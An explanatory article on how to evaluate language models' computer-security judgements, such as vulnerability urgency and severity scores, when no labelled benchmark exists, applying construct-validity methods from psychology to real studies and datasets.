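# Evaluating language models on security judgements when no labelled benchmark exists

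## Security judgements without an answer key

Language models now make computer security judgements that used to need a specialist, such as how severe a software flaw is, how much risk a downloaded package carries, or which part of a program a reviewer should read first. Evaluating a model normally means comparing its answers with known correct ones. For many security judgements nobody has worked out the correct answers, so the evaluator has to reason from indirect evidence: whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, whether its scores differ between items that experts already believe differ, and whether a score changes when somebody repairs the code. Much of the method comes from psychologists, who met the same problem in the middle of the twentieth century when they wanted to test for traits such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly.

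### One task and its vocabulary

In a hypothetical example, a program has 200 functions, each a named block of code that does one job. A language model reads every function and scores from 0 to 10 how urgently a security reviewer should read it. The reviewer has time to read about 20.

Real teams do much the same. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for unknown flaws in open-source software. The model first ranked each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the search began with the highest-ranked files. In *Sift or Get Off the PoC* (2025), the task was to find which of over 2,000 functions changed in a firmware update had fixed a login bypass. *Antaeus* (2026) has a model rank the functions in a whole code repository, so that only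 the top ones get resource-intensive analysis and the human auditor has fewer reports to check.

Scoring the 200 functions is a judgement task, in which a model gives an item a score, rank or class that calls for expert assessment. The construct is the property that the score is meant to measure, in this case urgency. That word is too vague to calculate with, so a function counts as urgent here if it contains a flaw that an outside attacker could exploit. The ground truth is the correct answer for each function, whether or not anyone knows it. A label is an answer that somebody recorded, and it may be wrong. People often confuse the two. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) compares models' decisions about which vulnerabilities to handle first with the decisions in Vulnrichment, a US government set of annotations, and refers to those annotations as ground truth, although they are labels by the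 definitions used here.

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Without labels, the evaluator falls back on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the missing ground truth. One possible proxy is whether the developers later changed a function as part of a security fix.

Suppose that an all-knowing observer has marked 10 of the 200 functions as urgent. The base rate, the share of all items that have the property, is 5%. The model flags 20 functions by giving them a score of 7 or more, and 6 of those are urgent. Precision, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, is 6/20, or 30%. Recall, the share of deserving items that the model flags, is 6/10, or 60%. Both can change if the evaluator moves the threshold.

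AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random item from one group scores above a random item from another, counting ties as half. Ten urgent and 190 other functions make 1,900 pairs. If the urgent function has the higher score in 1,560 of them and the two tie in 140, then

AUROC = (1,560 + ½ × 140) / 1,900 ≈ 0.86.

A model that scored at random would get about 0.5, and one that put every urgent function above every other would get 1.

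Kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two human reviewers each call 20 of the 200 functions urgent, and 8 functions are on both lists. They agree on those 8 and on the 168 that neither picked, which is 176 out of 200, or 88%. But two people who each picked 20 functions blindly would already agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them on average. So

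kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33,

which is a good deal less impressive than 88%. In *Prompting the Priorities*, kappa between the models' decisions and the Vulnrichment labels ran from 0.06 to 0.10, hardly better than chance. (That version of kappa gives no credit for near misses.)

### Why the labels are missing

Urgent functions are rare. An expert who labelled a random 20 of the 200 would find one urgent function on average, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

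Newly found flaws stay secret for a while because publishing them before they are fixed would help attackers. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so they published cryptographic fingerprints for some and promised the details later. There are also too few people to check the flaws that models report. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by May 22, 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%), and nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the rest. Echo, which compiled the figures, adds that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the 90.8% may describe only the most promising candidates.

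Experts don't always agree on a label. The model rated one flaw in the storage software MinIO Critical, an outside security firm rated it High, and MinIO's maintainers rated it Medium because an attacker would already need a root credential and could then only read data. Across 27 of the model's findings that had entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, Help Net Security counts 14 where the model's severity rating differed from the independent or maintainers' rating, and the model's was higher in 13 of those.

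Carlini and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. Both sets are small and neither is a random sample, so the figures need not conflict. One likely reason for the gap is that severity depends on how people deploy the software, which maintainers know but is hard to infer from source code. An evaluator would rate the model very highly using the contractors' ratings as labels, but not using the maintainers'.

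Flaws can also go unnoticed for many years. The same search turned up a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg that every human reviewer and automated tester had missed. Throughout that time, a label of "no flaw" on that code would have looked right. The underlying mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only when developers restructured the code in 2010, so the correct label changed that year.

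How exploitable a flaw is depends partly on the attacker, and attackers change too. Starting from the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Help Net Security points out that the test removed the browser's sandbox and other defences. A label of "very hard to exploit" based on the older model's results would have needed changing when the newer model came out. Attackers can also adapt to the model doing the judging. If they learn that it gives low scores to functions with dull names and reassuring comments, they can disguise a backdoor that way.

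The remaining difficulty is logical. One confirmed exploit is enough to show that a function is flawed, but a function can go years without one and still be unsafe. According to Anthropic, Mozilla's tests with Mythos Preview led it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number that Opus 4.6 had helped it find in Firefox 148. Firefox is very unlikely to have become ten times less secure in two versions, so the increase reflects a better search.

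### HAWK

Expert review can fall far short of proving a system safe, as a recent case from cryptography shows. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for verifying that digital information is authentic, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its security rested on the difficulty of recognising that two lattices, regular grids of points in very many dimensions, are the same shape seen in different ways. According to the designers' site, Hawk, they submitted the scheme in June 2023 to a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, where it was one of 40 candidates in the first round and one of 14 in the second. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on May 14 that HAWK was among the nine candidates remaining after a further 18 months of evaluation.

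On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice expert. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the attack reduces the expected work to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling the parameters would compensate for the attack but make HAWK uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

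In June 2026, the best labels available for the nine candidates came from two years of expert review. If someone had then asked a language model to score each candidate for the chance that its claimed security was too high, a high score for HAWK would have counted as an error against those labels.

The reviewers had not been careless. In the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, the cryptographer John Preuß Mattsson quotes NIST's warning about HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions". A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry of the lattice could halve the number of security bits. Nobody knew of such a symmetry, so they added that their work "does not affect the security of HAWK". The model later found one. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden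 researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human reached similar results later the same week as the model.

Ducas also says that HAWK was not completely broken, and the attack remains impractical for larger keys. So neither "secure" nor "broken" would be a good label even now. A more specific claim turned out to be false, that keys of a given size provide a given amount of security, and a label for that claim would be more useful than one for HAWK as a whole.

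The same caution applies to the model's own verdicts. When Anthropic asked the model to improve on the known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, its first answer was that no improvement was possible. After some encouragement and several days of work, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a weakened version of AES with 7 of the full 10 rounds.

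### What it means for a score to be valid

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to validate a psychological test when no available outside measure is good enough to settle what the test ought to report. The paper calls such a measure a criterion. With a good criterion, researchers can validate the test by correlating its scores with the criterion. But a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity", for instance, may sample the trait no better than the test does. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct, and that evidence has to come from many sources.

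Construct validation relies on a network of expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call nomological (from the Greek for law). Some relations link the construct to observable things, and others link observable things, or constructs, to each other. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. It correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they count against the rival interpretation that the test measures academic ambition.

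A network for the 200 functions is easy to draft. Functions that handle data from the internet should score higher on average than functions that define constants. A score should fall when a developer adds a missing permission check and stay the same when someone renames a variable. Scores should agree better with experienced reviewers than with novices, and they should not simply follow the length of the function.

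Comparing internet-facing functions with constant definitions is a known-groups check, which tests whether scores differ between groups already believed to differ in the construct. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale of attitudes toward the church, which two earlier psychologists checked by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Attendance is an imperfect sign of attitude, so a difference gives the scale only modest support, but the lack of one would have seriously challenged it. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that the groups should overlap and that too close a match between group and score is suspicious. If a language model scored every internet-facing function above every constant definition, it may have sorted the code by type without looking for flaws, since plenty of code that handles internet data is sound.

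The paper also uses correlations to estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the intended trait, and the method applies well to urgency scores. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the variation in the scores (leaving aside random error) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. Now suppose the model's urgency scores correlate 0.70 with function length. If length were irrelevant to urgency, 49% of the variation would be unrelated to urgency and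 at most 51% could reflect it. But long functions have more room for mistakes, so an evaluator has to justify assuming that length is irrelevant.

When a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the test, with the measure it was compared to, or with the theory behind the prediction. This makes failures easy to explain away, so Cronbach and Meehl set two limits. Nobody can keep claiming validity after repeated negative results, and whoever makes the claim must spell out the theoretical network clearly enough for others to reject it. The second condition matters for a construct like urgency, which one reviewer may take to mean "likely to contain a flaw" and another "disastrous if it did". Evidence that convinces the first reviewer may not convince the second. Cronbach and Meehl add that even after a long run of successes, a construct is "at best adopted" and never proved correct.

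A measure can become more reliable than the opinions that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and nobody today would use touch to correct one. A model's scores could in principle become more reliable than expert opinion in the same way. But thermometers had the support of steady melting points, agreement between observers and eventually a physical theory of heat, and no security score currently has nearly as much support.

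### Agreement between different methods

If a model gives nearly the same 200 scores twice, the repeat would not confirm them by the standard in Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They treat agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait as reliability, and look for validity in agreement between two ways that are as different as possible, which they call convergent evidence. Two runs of the same model are about as similar as two methods can get, and two models trained on much the same text are nearly as similar.

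They also ask for evidence that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of something else, which they call discriminant evidence. This matters because every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In one study they cite, schoolchildren who rated each other mostly recorded a general impression. Their ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test.

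Their remedy is to measure more than one trait by more than one method and compare all the correlations. In an invented example, the model scores the 200 functions for urgency and, separately, for how hard they are to maintain. Human reviewers then rank them on both.

| Pair of measures | What the pair shares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model's urgency, reviewers' urgency | construct | 0.45 |
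| Model's maintenance, reviewers' maintenance | construct | 0.50 |
| Model's urgency, model's maintenance | method | 0.70 |
| Reviewers' urgency, reviewers' maintenance | method | 0.30 |
| Model's urgency, reviewers' maintenance | neither | 0.25 |
| Model's maintenance, reviewers' urgency | neither | 0.28 |

Campbell and Fiske would first want the correlations for a shared construct to be clearly above zero, and 0.45 and 0.50 are. Those values should also exceed the ones for pairs that share nothing, which they do. And they should exceed the ones for pairs that share only a method. Here the model fails, because its urgency scores resemble its own maintenance scores (0.70) more than they resemble the reviewers' view of urgency (0.45). It may be scoring how messy the code looks and calling the result urgency. An evaluator who had seen only the 0.45 would have been fairly pleased. (Campbell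 and Fiske's remaining requirement, that the constructs relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three constructs to mean much.)

The same thing happens with real benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and tested which of the rest rank models alike. Safety benchmarks that aim at the same concept often correlated only weakly. A shared answer format predicted similarity better (regression coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). When they divided the benchmarks only into those graded by an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) and all the rest, the effect of concept disappeared. Desai and colleagues note that two benchmarks can correlate weakly without either being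 badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several dimensions.

### Having a benchmark does not settle the matter

Labels help enormously, but a labelled test can still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 12.3%, the items came only from datasets that were easy to get, which can skew a test unintentionally. For example, an exam that students sit without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's marks on it are weak evidence of how it handles awkward ones.

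Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement, measured with a variant of kappa, averaged 0.524. The reviewers were specialists answering set questions about published papers in their own field.

Security benchmarks look no better. *MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025) graded nine cybersecurity question-and-answer benchmarks on 44 criteria, each from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 2.7 to 3.6. Most did well on reproducibility but poorly on whether rewording a question changes the answer, and on basics such as repeated runs and error bars. The graders were only three people and a language model, so the exact marks mean little, but the same weaknesses would also be problems for the urgency scores.

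### Four claims of rising difficulty

"The model is good at this" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. For the 200 functions, someone might claim that:

1. the scores are not noise;
2. one model ranks the functions better than another does;
3. the ranking tracks urgency;
4. the error rates are low enough for a stated use.

To show that scores are not noise, an evaluator needs repeated runs and a comparison between cases that should score differently. Repeated runs alone are not enough, because a model that gave every function a 5 would be perfectly repeatable. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) give an example from chatbot safety in *When No Benchmark Exists*. They tested whether their scoring tool could distinguish models that normally refuse harmful requests from copies with that refusal disabled. It could, with AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00 across the set-ups they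 considered reliable. They state that this shows only that the tool responds to the behaviour of the model under test, not that the scores reflect safety in real use. Similarly, a program that scored functions by counting their lines would pass a test for noise without measuring security.

Comparing two models requires a common measure, the same items for both, and an estimate of uncertainty. The measure can be a flawed proxy as long as its flaws do not favour one model. If the proxy is resemblance to published vulnerabilities, a model that has memorised more of them may score higher without judging any better. Small samples also make differences hard to establish. With 10 urgent functions and 190 others, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.09 by the usual approximation, so a model at 0.74 is not clearly worse. Scoring both models on the same functions usually reduces the uncertainty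 in the difference, since some functions are hard for both. The model that scores higher may still perform poorly.

Cronbach and Meehl's network applies to the claim that a ranking tracks urgency. Supporting that claim requires several predictions that could have failed, evidence from methods unlike the model, and a serious attempt to rule out confounders. A confounder is a feature, such as length, that could produce the predicted pattern without any sound judgement. No single check is enough. For instance, internet-facing functions tend to be long, so the line-counting program would probably pass the known-groups check too.

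Even a ranking that tracks urgency well doesn't determine the error rates. If every score in the example were halved, the order of the functions and the AUROC of 0.86 would stay the same, but no function would reach the threshold of 7, and recall would drop from 60% to zero. Precision and recall depend on the threshold and the collection of code, and whether they are good enough depends on how people use the scores. If the reviewer reads the top 20 functions first and the others later, finding 6 of the 10 urgent ones early is a gain, since 20 functions picked at random would contain about one. But if nobody reads the other 180, the product ships with four exploitable flaws.

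This claim therefore needs a stated use, a view of how much harm each kind of error does, and either labels on a random sample or explicit assumptions in their place. The labels have to cover functions that the model did not flag. The 90.8% that Help Net Security reports is a precision for a hand-picked set, so even if it is accurate, it can't show how many flaws the model missed. In the example, the four missed functions are among the 180 with low scores, and a reviewer who labelled 60 of those at random would expect to find one or two.

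## Choosing a substitute for the missing labels

Labelling 60 of the 200 functions by hand could take an expert weeks, so most evaluators first look for a proxy in existing data. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies in which the same few public sources recur. These are CVE entries, CVSS severity scores (0 to 10), the US agency CISA's KEV catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, and EPSS, a model that forecasts the chance of exploitation within 30 days. Evaluators can also make a proxy by planting flaws or malware in clean code, or by running a test whose outcome a machine can verify.

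| Proxy | What it measures | What it omits | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past vulnerability records | Flaws that somebody found and reported | Flaws nobody has found or disclosed | Marks harmless code that changed in the same fix, and treats unexamined code as safe |
| Severity ratings | An assessor's view of a known flaw | Flaws nobody has rated, and how a given team uses the software | Follows the assessor's assumptions or the wording of the report |
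| Observed exploitation | Attacks that somebody noticed | Unnoticed attacks, and usable flaws that attackers ignored | Changes with the length of the observation period |
| Planted flaws or malware | Recognition of what the designer inserted | Whatever the designer didn't think of | Makes the items too easy, and assumes that the original code is clean |
| Machine-verified outcomes | An effect that a test reproduced, such as a crash | Flaws without that effect, or that nobody triggered | Misses intermittent effects, and leaves cause and severity open |

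### Vulnerability records

A CVE entry describes a flaw in a product, so evaluators who need labels for individual functions need a way to derive them. Big-Vul, a dataset of 188,636 functions, does this by following links from CVE records to the patches that fixed the flaws. It marks every function with changed lines as vulnerable and every other function in the same files as not vulnerable. If a developer fixes an overflow and tidies up a neighbouring function in the same patch, Big-Vul wrongly marks the neighbouring function as vulnerable.

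Such labels are considered unreliable. The survey *Direction for Detection* (2024) reports that 20% of samples in the Devign dataset, 45% in a subset of Big-Vul and 71% in D2A are mislabelled. Those figures come from *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023), whose finding is narrower. Croft and colleagues checked whether functions labelled "vulnerable" were relevant to the reported flaw or tool warning behind the label, but not whether anyone could exploit them. They didn't check the "not vulnerable" labels because no source can establish that code is safe.

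The study's error rates of up to 71% apply only to functions labelled "vulnerable". In D2A, just 1.44% of functions carry that label, so the wrong ones make up about 1% of the dataset. The same calculation gives about 2.6% for Big-Vul and 9% for Devign. These figures leave out flaws in functions not labelled "vulnerable", whose number is unknown. The errors still have a large effect on measured recall. If 45% of Big-Vul's "vulnerable" functions are harmless, a perfect judge would call them harmless and appear to miss 45% of the vulnerabilities.

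The labelling methods probably explain part of the difference. D2A relies on automatic code-checker warnings that disappeared after a bug fix, whereas researchers filtered Devign's fixes by hand.

In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) applied a stricter standard to a dataset for training models to repair flaws, which combines Big-Vul with a similar collection. A label also had to name the right type of weakness, and a sample had to contain enough code to show that the flaw existed and the repair worked. Among samples from the ten most dangerous weakness types, 56% had incorrect labels, 44% were incomplete, and only 31% were both accurate and complete. The dataset had received a quality badge from the computing society ACM that requires an independent audit.

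Samples that appear in both the training and test data cause a separate problem. One repair model had a reported accuracy of 44%. Its average accuracy fell to 9% when Yadav and Wilson removed the test samples from its training data, and to 13% when they instead removed the training samples from the test set. A test on old CVEs can reward memorization in the same way, because a language model may have read the public record of a flaw during training.

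### What wrong labels do to an accuracy figure

Suppose that a judge, meaning here the model under test, answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. The labels are wrong 20% of the time, and the two sets of errors are independent. The judge agrees with the label when both are right and also when both are wrong, so

apparent accuracy = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If 20% of the substitute labels are wrong, a perfect judge would appear 80% accurate. A judge that is right 95% of the time would appear 77% accurate, so the real difference of five points would shrink to three, and a small test could easily miss it.

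An evaluator who knows the rate of label error can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9.

But the labels' error rate is rarely known precisely. If an expert rechecks 50 labels and finds 10 wrong, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 9% to 31%. An apparent accuracy of 74% would then be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 79% to 100%.

The correction also fails if the errors aren't independent. The table below shows four judges tested on 100 items, 20 of which have wrong labels.

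| Judge | Truly right | Where its errors fall | Appears right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | nowhere | 80 |
| Good, independent errors | 90 | anywhere | 74 |
| Good, shared errors | 90 | only on wrongly labelled items | 90 |
| Mediocre, identical errors | 80 | on exactly the 20 wrongly labelled items | 100 |

The mediocre judge ranks first and the perfect judge third because each error that a judge shares with the labels counts as a success, while a correct answer on a wrongly labelled item counts as a failure. A language model could share errors with the labels because it learned from the same public records or read the same misleading description as the human labeller. If another language model produced the labels, the two models may have similar biases.

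### Severity ratings

CVSS scores are less objective than they look. A fixed formula computes them, but a person chooses the eight ratings it uses, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much confidential data the flaw exposes. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. The labels were the ratings that the vendor and reporter had agreed on.

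The best result with prompting alone matched the severity level (Low, Medium and so on) for 49.58% of reports, compared with 39.17% for always answering "Medium". The errors tended towards higher scores. In each of the 30 combinations of model and prompting method, at least 45.4% of reports were scored too high, and in one combination 91.0% were. The share scored too low never exceeded 47.9%. When the prompt included one worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports. Feng and colleagues suggest that a high score needs only one plausible attack, whereas a low score requires showing that nothing worse is possible, which reports rarely do. Mythos Preview's severity ratings also tended to be the higher ones in Help Net Security's comparison.

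Labels that were too low could produce the same pattern. One test avoids that problem because the answer comes from the CVSS specification. Its example is a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files of the computer. The specification says that this stays within a single security authority, since Word and the files it opens fall under the same one. All eight models said that the attack crossed a boundary, apparently because the damage was so large. At least some of the inflation is therefore the models' own. (A newer model answered correctly, though it may have remembered the published example.)

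The labels have faults as well. Feng and colleagues examined four reports that also had a rating in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, and the Huntr and NVD labels differed on three of them. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering the password. Huntr rated this flaw 8.1 and the NVD rated it 3.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the original report 6.1, reasoning that whoever changed the address could reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. The model gave 4.2 to a rewritten version that separated the demonstrated effect from the reporter's claims.

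The rewrite cut the model's error from 2.6 points to 0.7 against the NVD label, but raised it from 2.0 to 3.9 against the Huntr label. The Huntr score appears to include the same unclaimed takeover, so it may reflect the report's framing of the flaw. That risk is built into the process, because reporters help settle the rating and their rewards usually rise with severity. If the label does reflect the reporter's framing, a model that accepts that framing scores better for making the same error.

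For similar reasons, Ullah and colleagues treat a close match with published CVSS scores as agreement, not as evidence that a model judges severity better than an analyst. None of their 23 studies included a controlled comparison with analysts' decisions as the outcome.

### Observed exploitation

Exploitation is closer to what defenders care about, but a flaw with no recorded attack may still be exploitable. Attackers may have used it without being noticed, ignored it because few people run the software, or lost their chance because the vendor fixed it quickly.

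An exploitation label also depends on the observation window and the list curator's policy (Ullah et al.). If the first known attack comes 45 days after publication, the flaw counts as unexploited in a 30-day study and exploited in a 90-day one, even though the correct forecast on the first day could be the same in both.

EPSS gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, but it is itself a model, so a language model whose exploitation forecasts match it will share any errors in EPSS. Neither KEV nor EPSS would help much with the 200 functions, because both cover only flaws that already have a CVE entry.

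### A weak correlation with two explanations

A proxy can also make good ratings look poor. In *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had the language model Qwen-Plus grade more than 4,500 open-source Android projects from A to E on code quality, security, testing and documentation. They found only weak correlations between a project's grades and its recorded CVEs or the secrets, such as access keys, that its developers had accidentally published. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model responds to surface signs of good practice and can't yet reliably predict deeper vulnerabilities.

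They may be right. The model saw only file listings, selected snippets, and summaries used to stay within its input limit, so it could easily have missed a flaw. Five letter grades also allow only coarse distinctions between projects.

But the outcomes are a questionable measure of the code the model read, because the CVEs came from matching bundled library versions against the NVD. One version of jackson-databind, a library that reads structured data, is linked to 64 CVEs. An app that bundles it is assigned all 64, no matter how carefully its developers wrote their own code, and even if the app never calls the flawed parts. Gu and colleagues call these links "potential".

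An automatic scanner identified the secrets, and it can mistake harmless strings for keys. It reported 829,580 secrets in projects from the app store F-Droid, including 151,610 in one repository. The average was about 234 per project, with a standard deviation above 4,200, so an ordinary correlation depends heavily on a few extreme projects.

A weak correlation between the grades and the CVE counts can't show whether the grades are poor or the CVE counts are a poor proxy for security. Suppose the two are related only because both reflect how secure the app is. The correlation between them is the product of their separate correlations with true security. A correlation of 0.12 could therefore come from good grades (0.6) and a poor proxy (0.2), or from poor grades (0.2) and a good proxy (0.6).

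The proxy was probably poor in this case, since a list of bundled libraries would predict the CVE counts far better than a careful reading of the app's own code. The model's grades may also have been poor. Expert grades for even 50 of the projects would help to check them, because the experts could judge the same material as the model.

### Planted malware and the XZ backdoor

Planting is attractive because the evaluator knows exactly what was inserted. *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a method for finding malicious changes in software updates that arrive as compiled programs, without source code. A tool first compares the old and new versions and lists the functions that were added, modified or removed. A language model then summarises each function and rates it none, low, medium or high in five categories: sensitive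 behaviour (B), such as opening a network connection; sensitive resources (R), such as system files; and the potential impact on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A).

A formula modelled on CVSS turns the ratings into a functional sensitivity score:

S = 1 − (1 − B)(1 − R)

M = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

score = 5.3 × S + 6.1 × M, rounded up to one decimal place, or 0 if M is 0.

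For B and R the four ratings are worth 0, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, and for C, I and A they are worth 0, 0.22, 0.39 and 0.56. A function that reads private files and sends them over the network might be rated "high" for B, R and C and "none" for I and A. Then S = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 and M = 0.56, and the score is 7.9. If the model lowers C to "low", the score drops to 5.8, and at "none" it drops to 0.

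A legitimate backup program would also contain a function like that. The score measures what a function touches and how much harm it could do, not whether it is malicious. The model therefore finishes by reading the summaries of the five or ten highest-scoring functions and deciding whether the update as a whole is malicious.

For the test, Udeshi and colleagues used six open-source projects, including the compression tool gzip and the database SQLite. They wrote three pieces of malware: one that encrypts the user's files for ransom, one that gives an attacker remote control, and one that uses the machine in attacks on servers. Each of 98 updates had one clean version and three infected versions, for a total of 392 comparisons containing 46,023 functions.

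Nobody had human scores for those functions, so Udeshi and colleagues in effect ran a known-groups check. With GPT-5 mini, the median score for injected functions was 3.0 points above the median for original ones. However, they averaged the scores within each program before comparing the groups. Averages vary less than individual scores, so a reviewer who reads functions one at a time would probably find more overlap than a 3.0-point gap would lead them to expect.

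For the final verdict, GPT-5 mini's best set-up had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.64. Three of every four comparisons contained malware, so calling every update malicious would give a precision of 0.75. If the two figures cover all 392 comparisons, the model caught about 188 of 294 malicious updates and raised about four false alarms on 98 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of roughly 4%. At these rates, if only one update in 1,000 were malicious, the model would catch about 6 of the 10 malicious updates in every 10,000 and raise about 400 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 1.5%.

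In 2024, somebody slipped a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression package present on most Linux systems, and others noticed it before it had spread widely. Udeshi and colleagues used this real case as a test, comparing the compromised version with an earlier one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each scored the two malicious functions among the top five of the 79 compared. A random ordering would do that about once in 300 tries.

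The verdicts were less consistent. GPT-5 called the update malicious whichever model had written the summaries. GPT-5 mini called it malicious when it read GPT-5's summaries but benign when it read its own. A team using only GPT-5 mini, the model with the 0.98 precision, would have had the backdoor near the top of its list but a verdict that the update was benign. This is a single, famous case that the models may have read about, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

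Success on the planted malware is weak evidence of success on malware whose code is disguised. The three planted programs were hidden from users, since only a special input triggers them, but their code was not disguised. It openly encrypts files or contacts a server, and the five categories cover such behaviour. A backdoor that weakens one comparison in a password check need not touch the network or any system file. If the model rates B, R and A "none" but recognises a high impact on both confidentiality and integrity, the score is 5.0, compared with 7.9 for the legitimate backup function. If the model also overlooks the impact, the score is 0.

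Failure would have been more informative, because a model that can't spot undisguised ransomware is unlikely to spot a careful backdoor. In a stronger test, people would plant malicious changes while trying to keep the scores low, and the test would also include harmless changes that look suspicious.

Designers can also leave clues by accident or for convenience. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates 51 days of records from a company where three employees pose a threat. A program controls every simulated event, so the labels are exact. But when one of them moves stolen files out, the log entry includes a field giving the day the theft began, a deliberate hint that real logs would not contain.

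The opposite fault is a correct label that nobody could work out from the input. In *SecJev*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 170,185 security questions and had two specialists answer 280 of them without seeing the labels. On 180 questions about applying a stated policy or reading a software tool's output, both specialists matched every label. For the other 100, the expected answer was the label that came with the original data, such as whether a vehicle's message had been manipulated in a simulation. The specialists agreed with each other on 81 of these, but 14 of their shared answers contradicted the label. Both found the evidence sufficient for only 28 of the 100.

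The labels could all be right, since whoever ran a simulation knows which messages were false. The reviewers' answers matched 70 and 81 of the 100 labels. Chen and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, trained on the same sources, averaged 85% accuracy on the full test sets for those five tasks. It may have learned real signs of attack that the reviewers didn't know, or quirks in how each source recorded its data, and we can't determine which from accuracy alone.

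### Outcomes that a machine can verify

Some claims can be checked without a labeller. If a program is supposed to crash the operating system, a machine can run it and detect whether the crash occurs. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked them to report every flaw that could crash it. Each report had to include a program that triggers the crash and an explanation of the cause. An automatic system ran the program on four fresh pairs of virtual machines and accepted the crash if it occurred in any of them.

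Crash replays need some care because a flaw may not crash the machine every time. The study accepted 248 findings, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. Of these, 62 crashed the machine in only one to three of the four replays. A single replay would have reproduced a crash for about 89% of the accepted findings.

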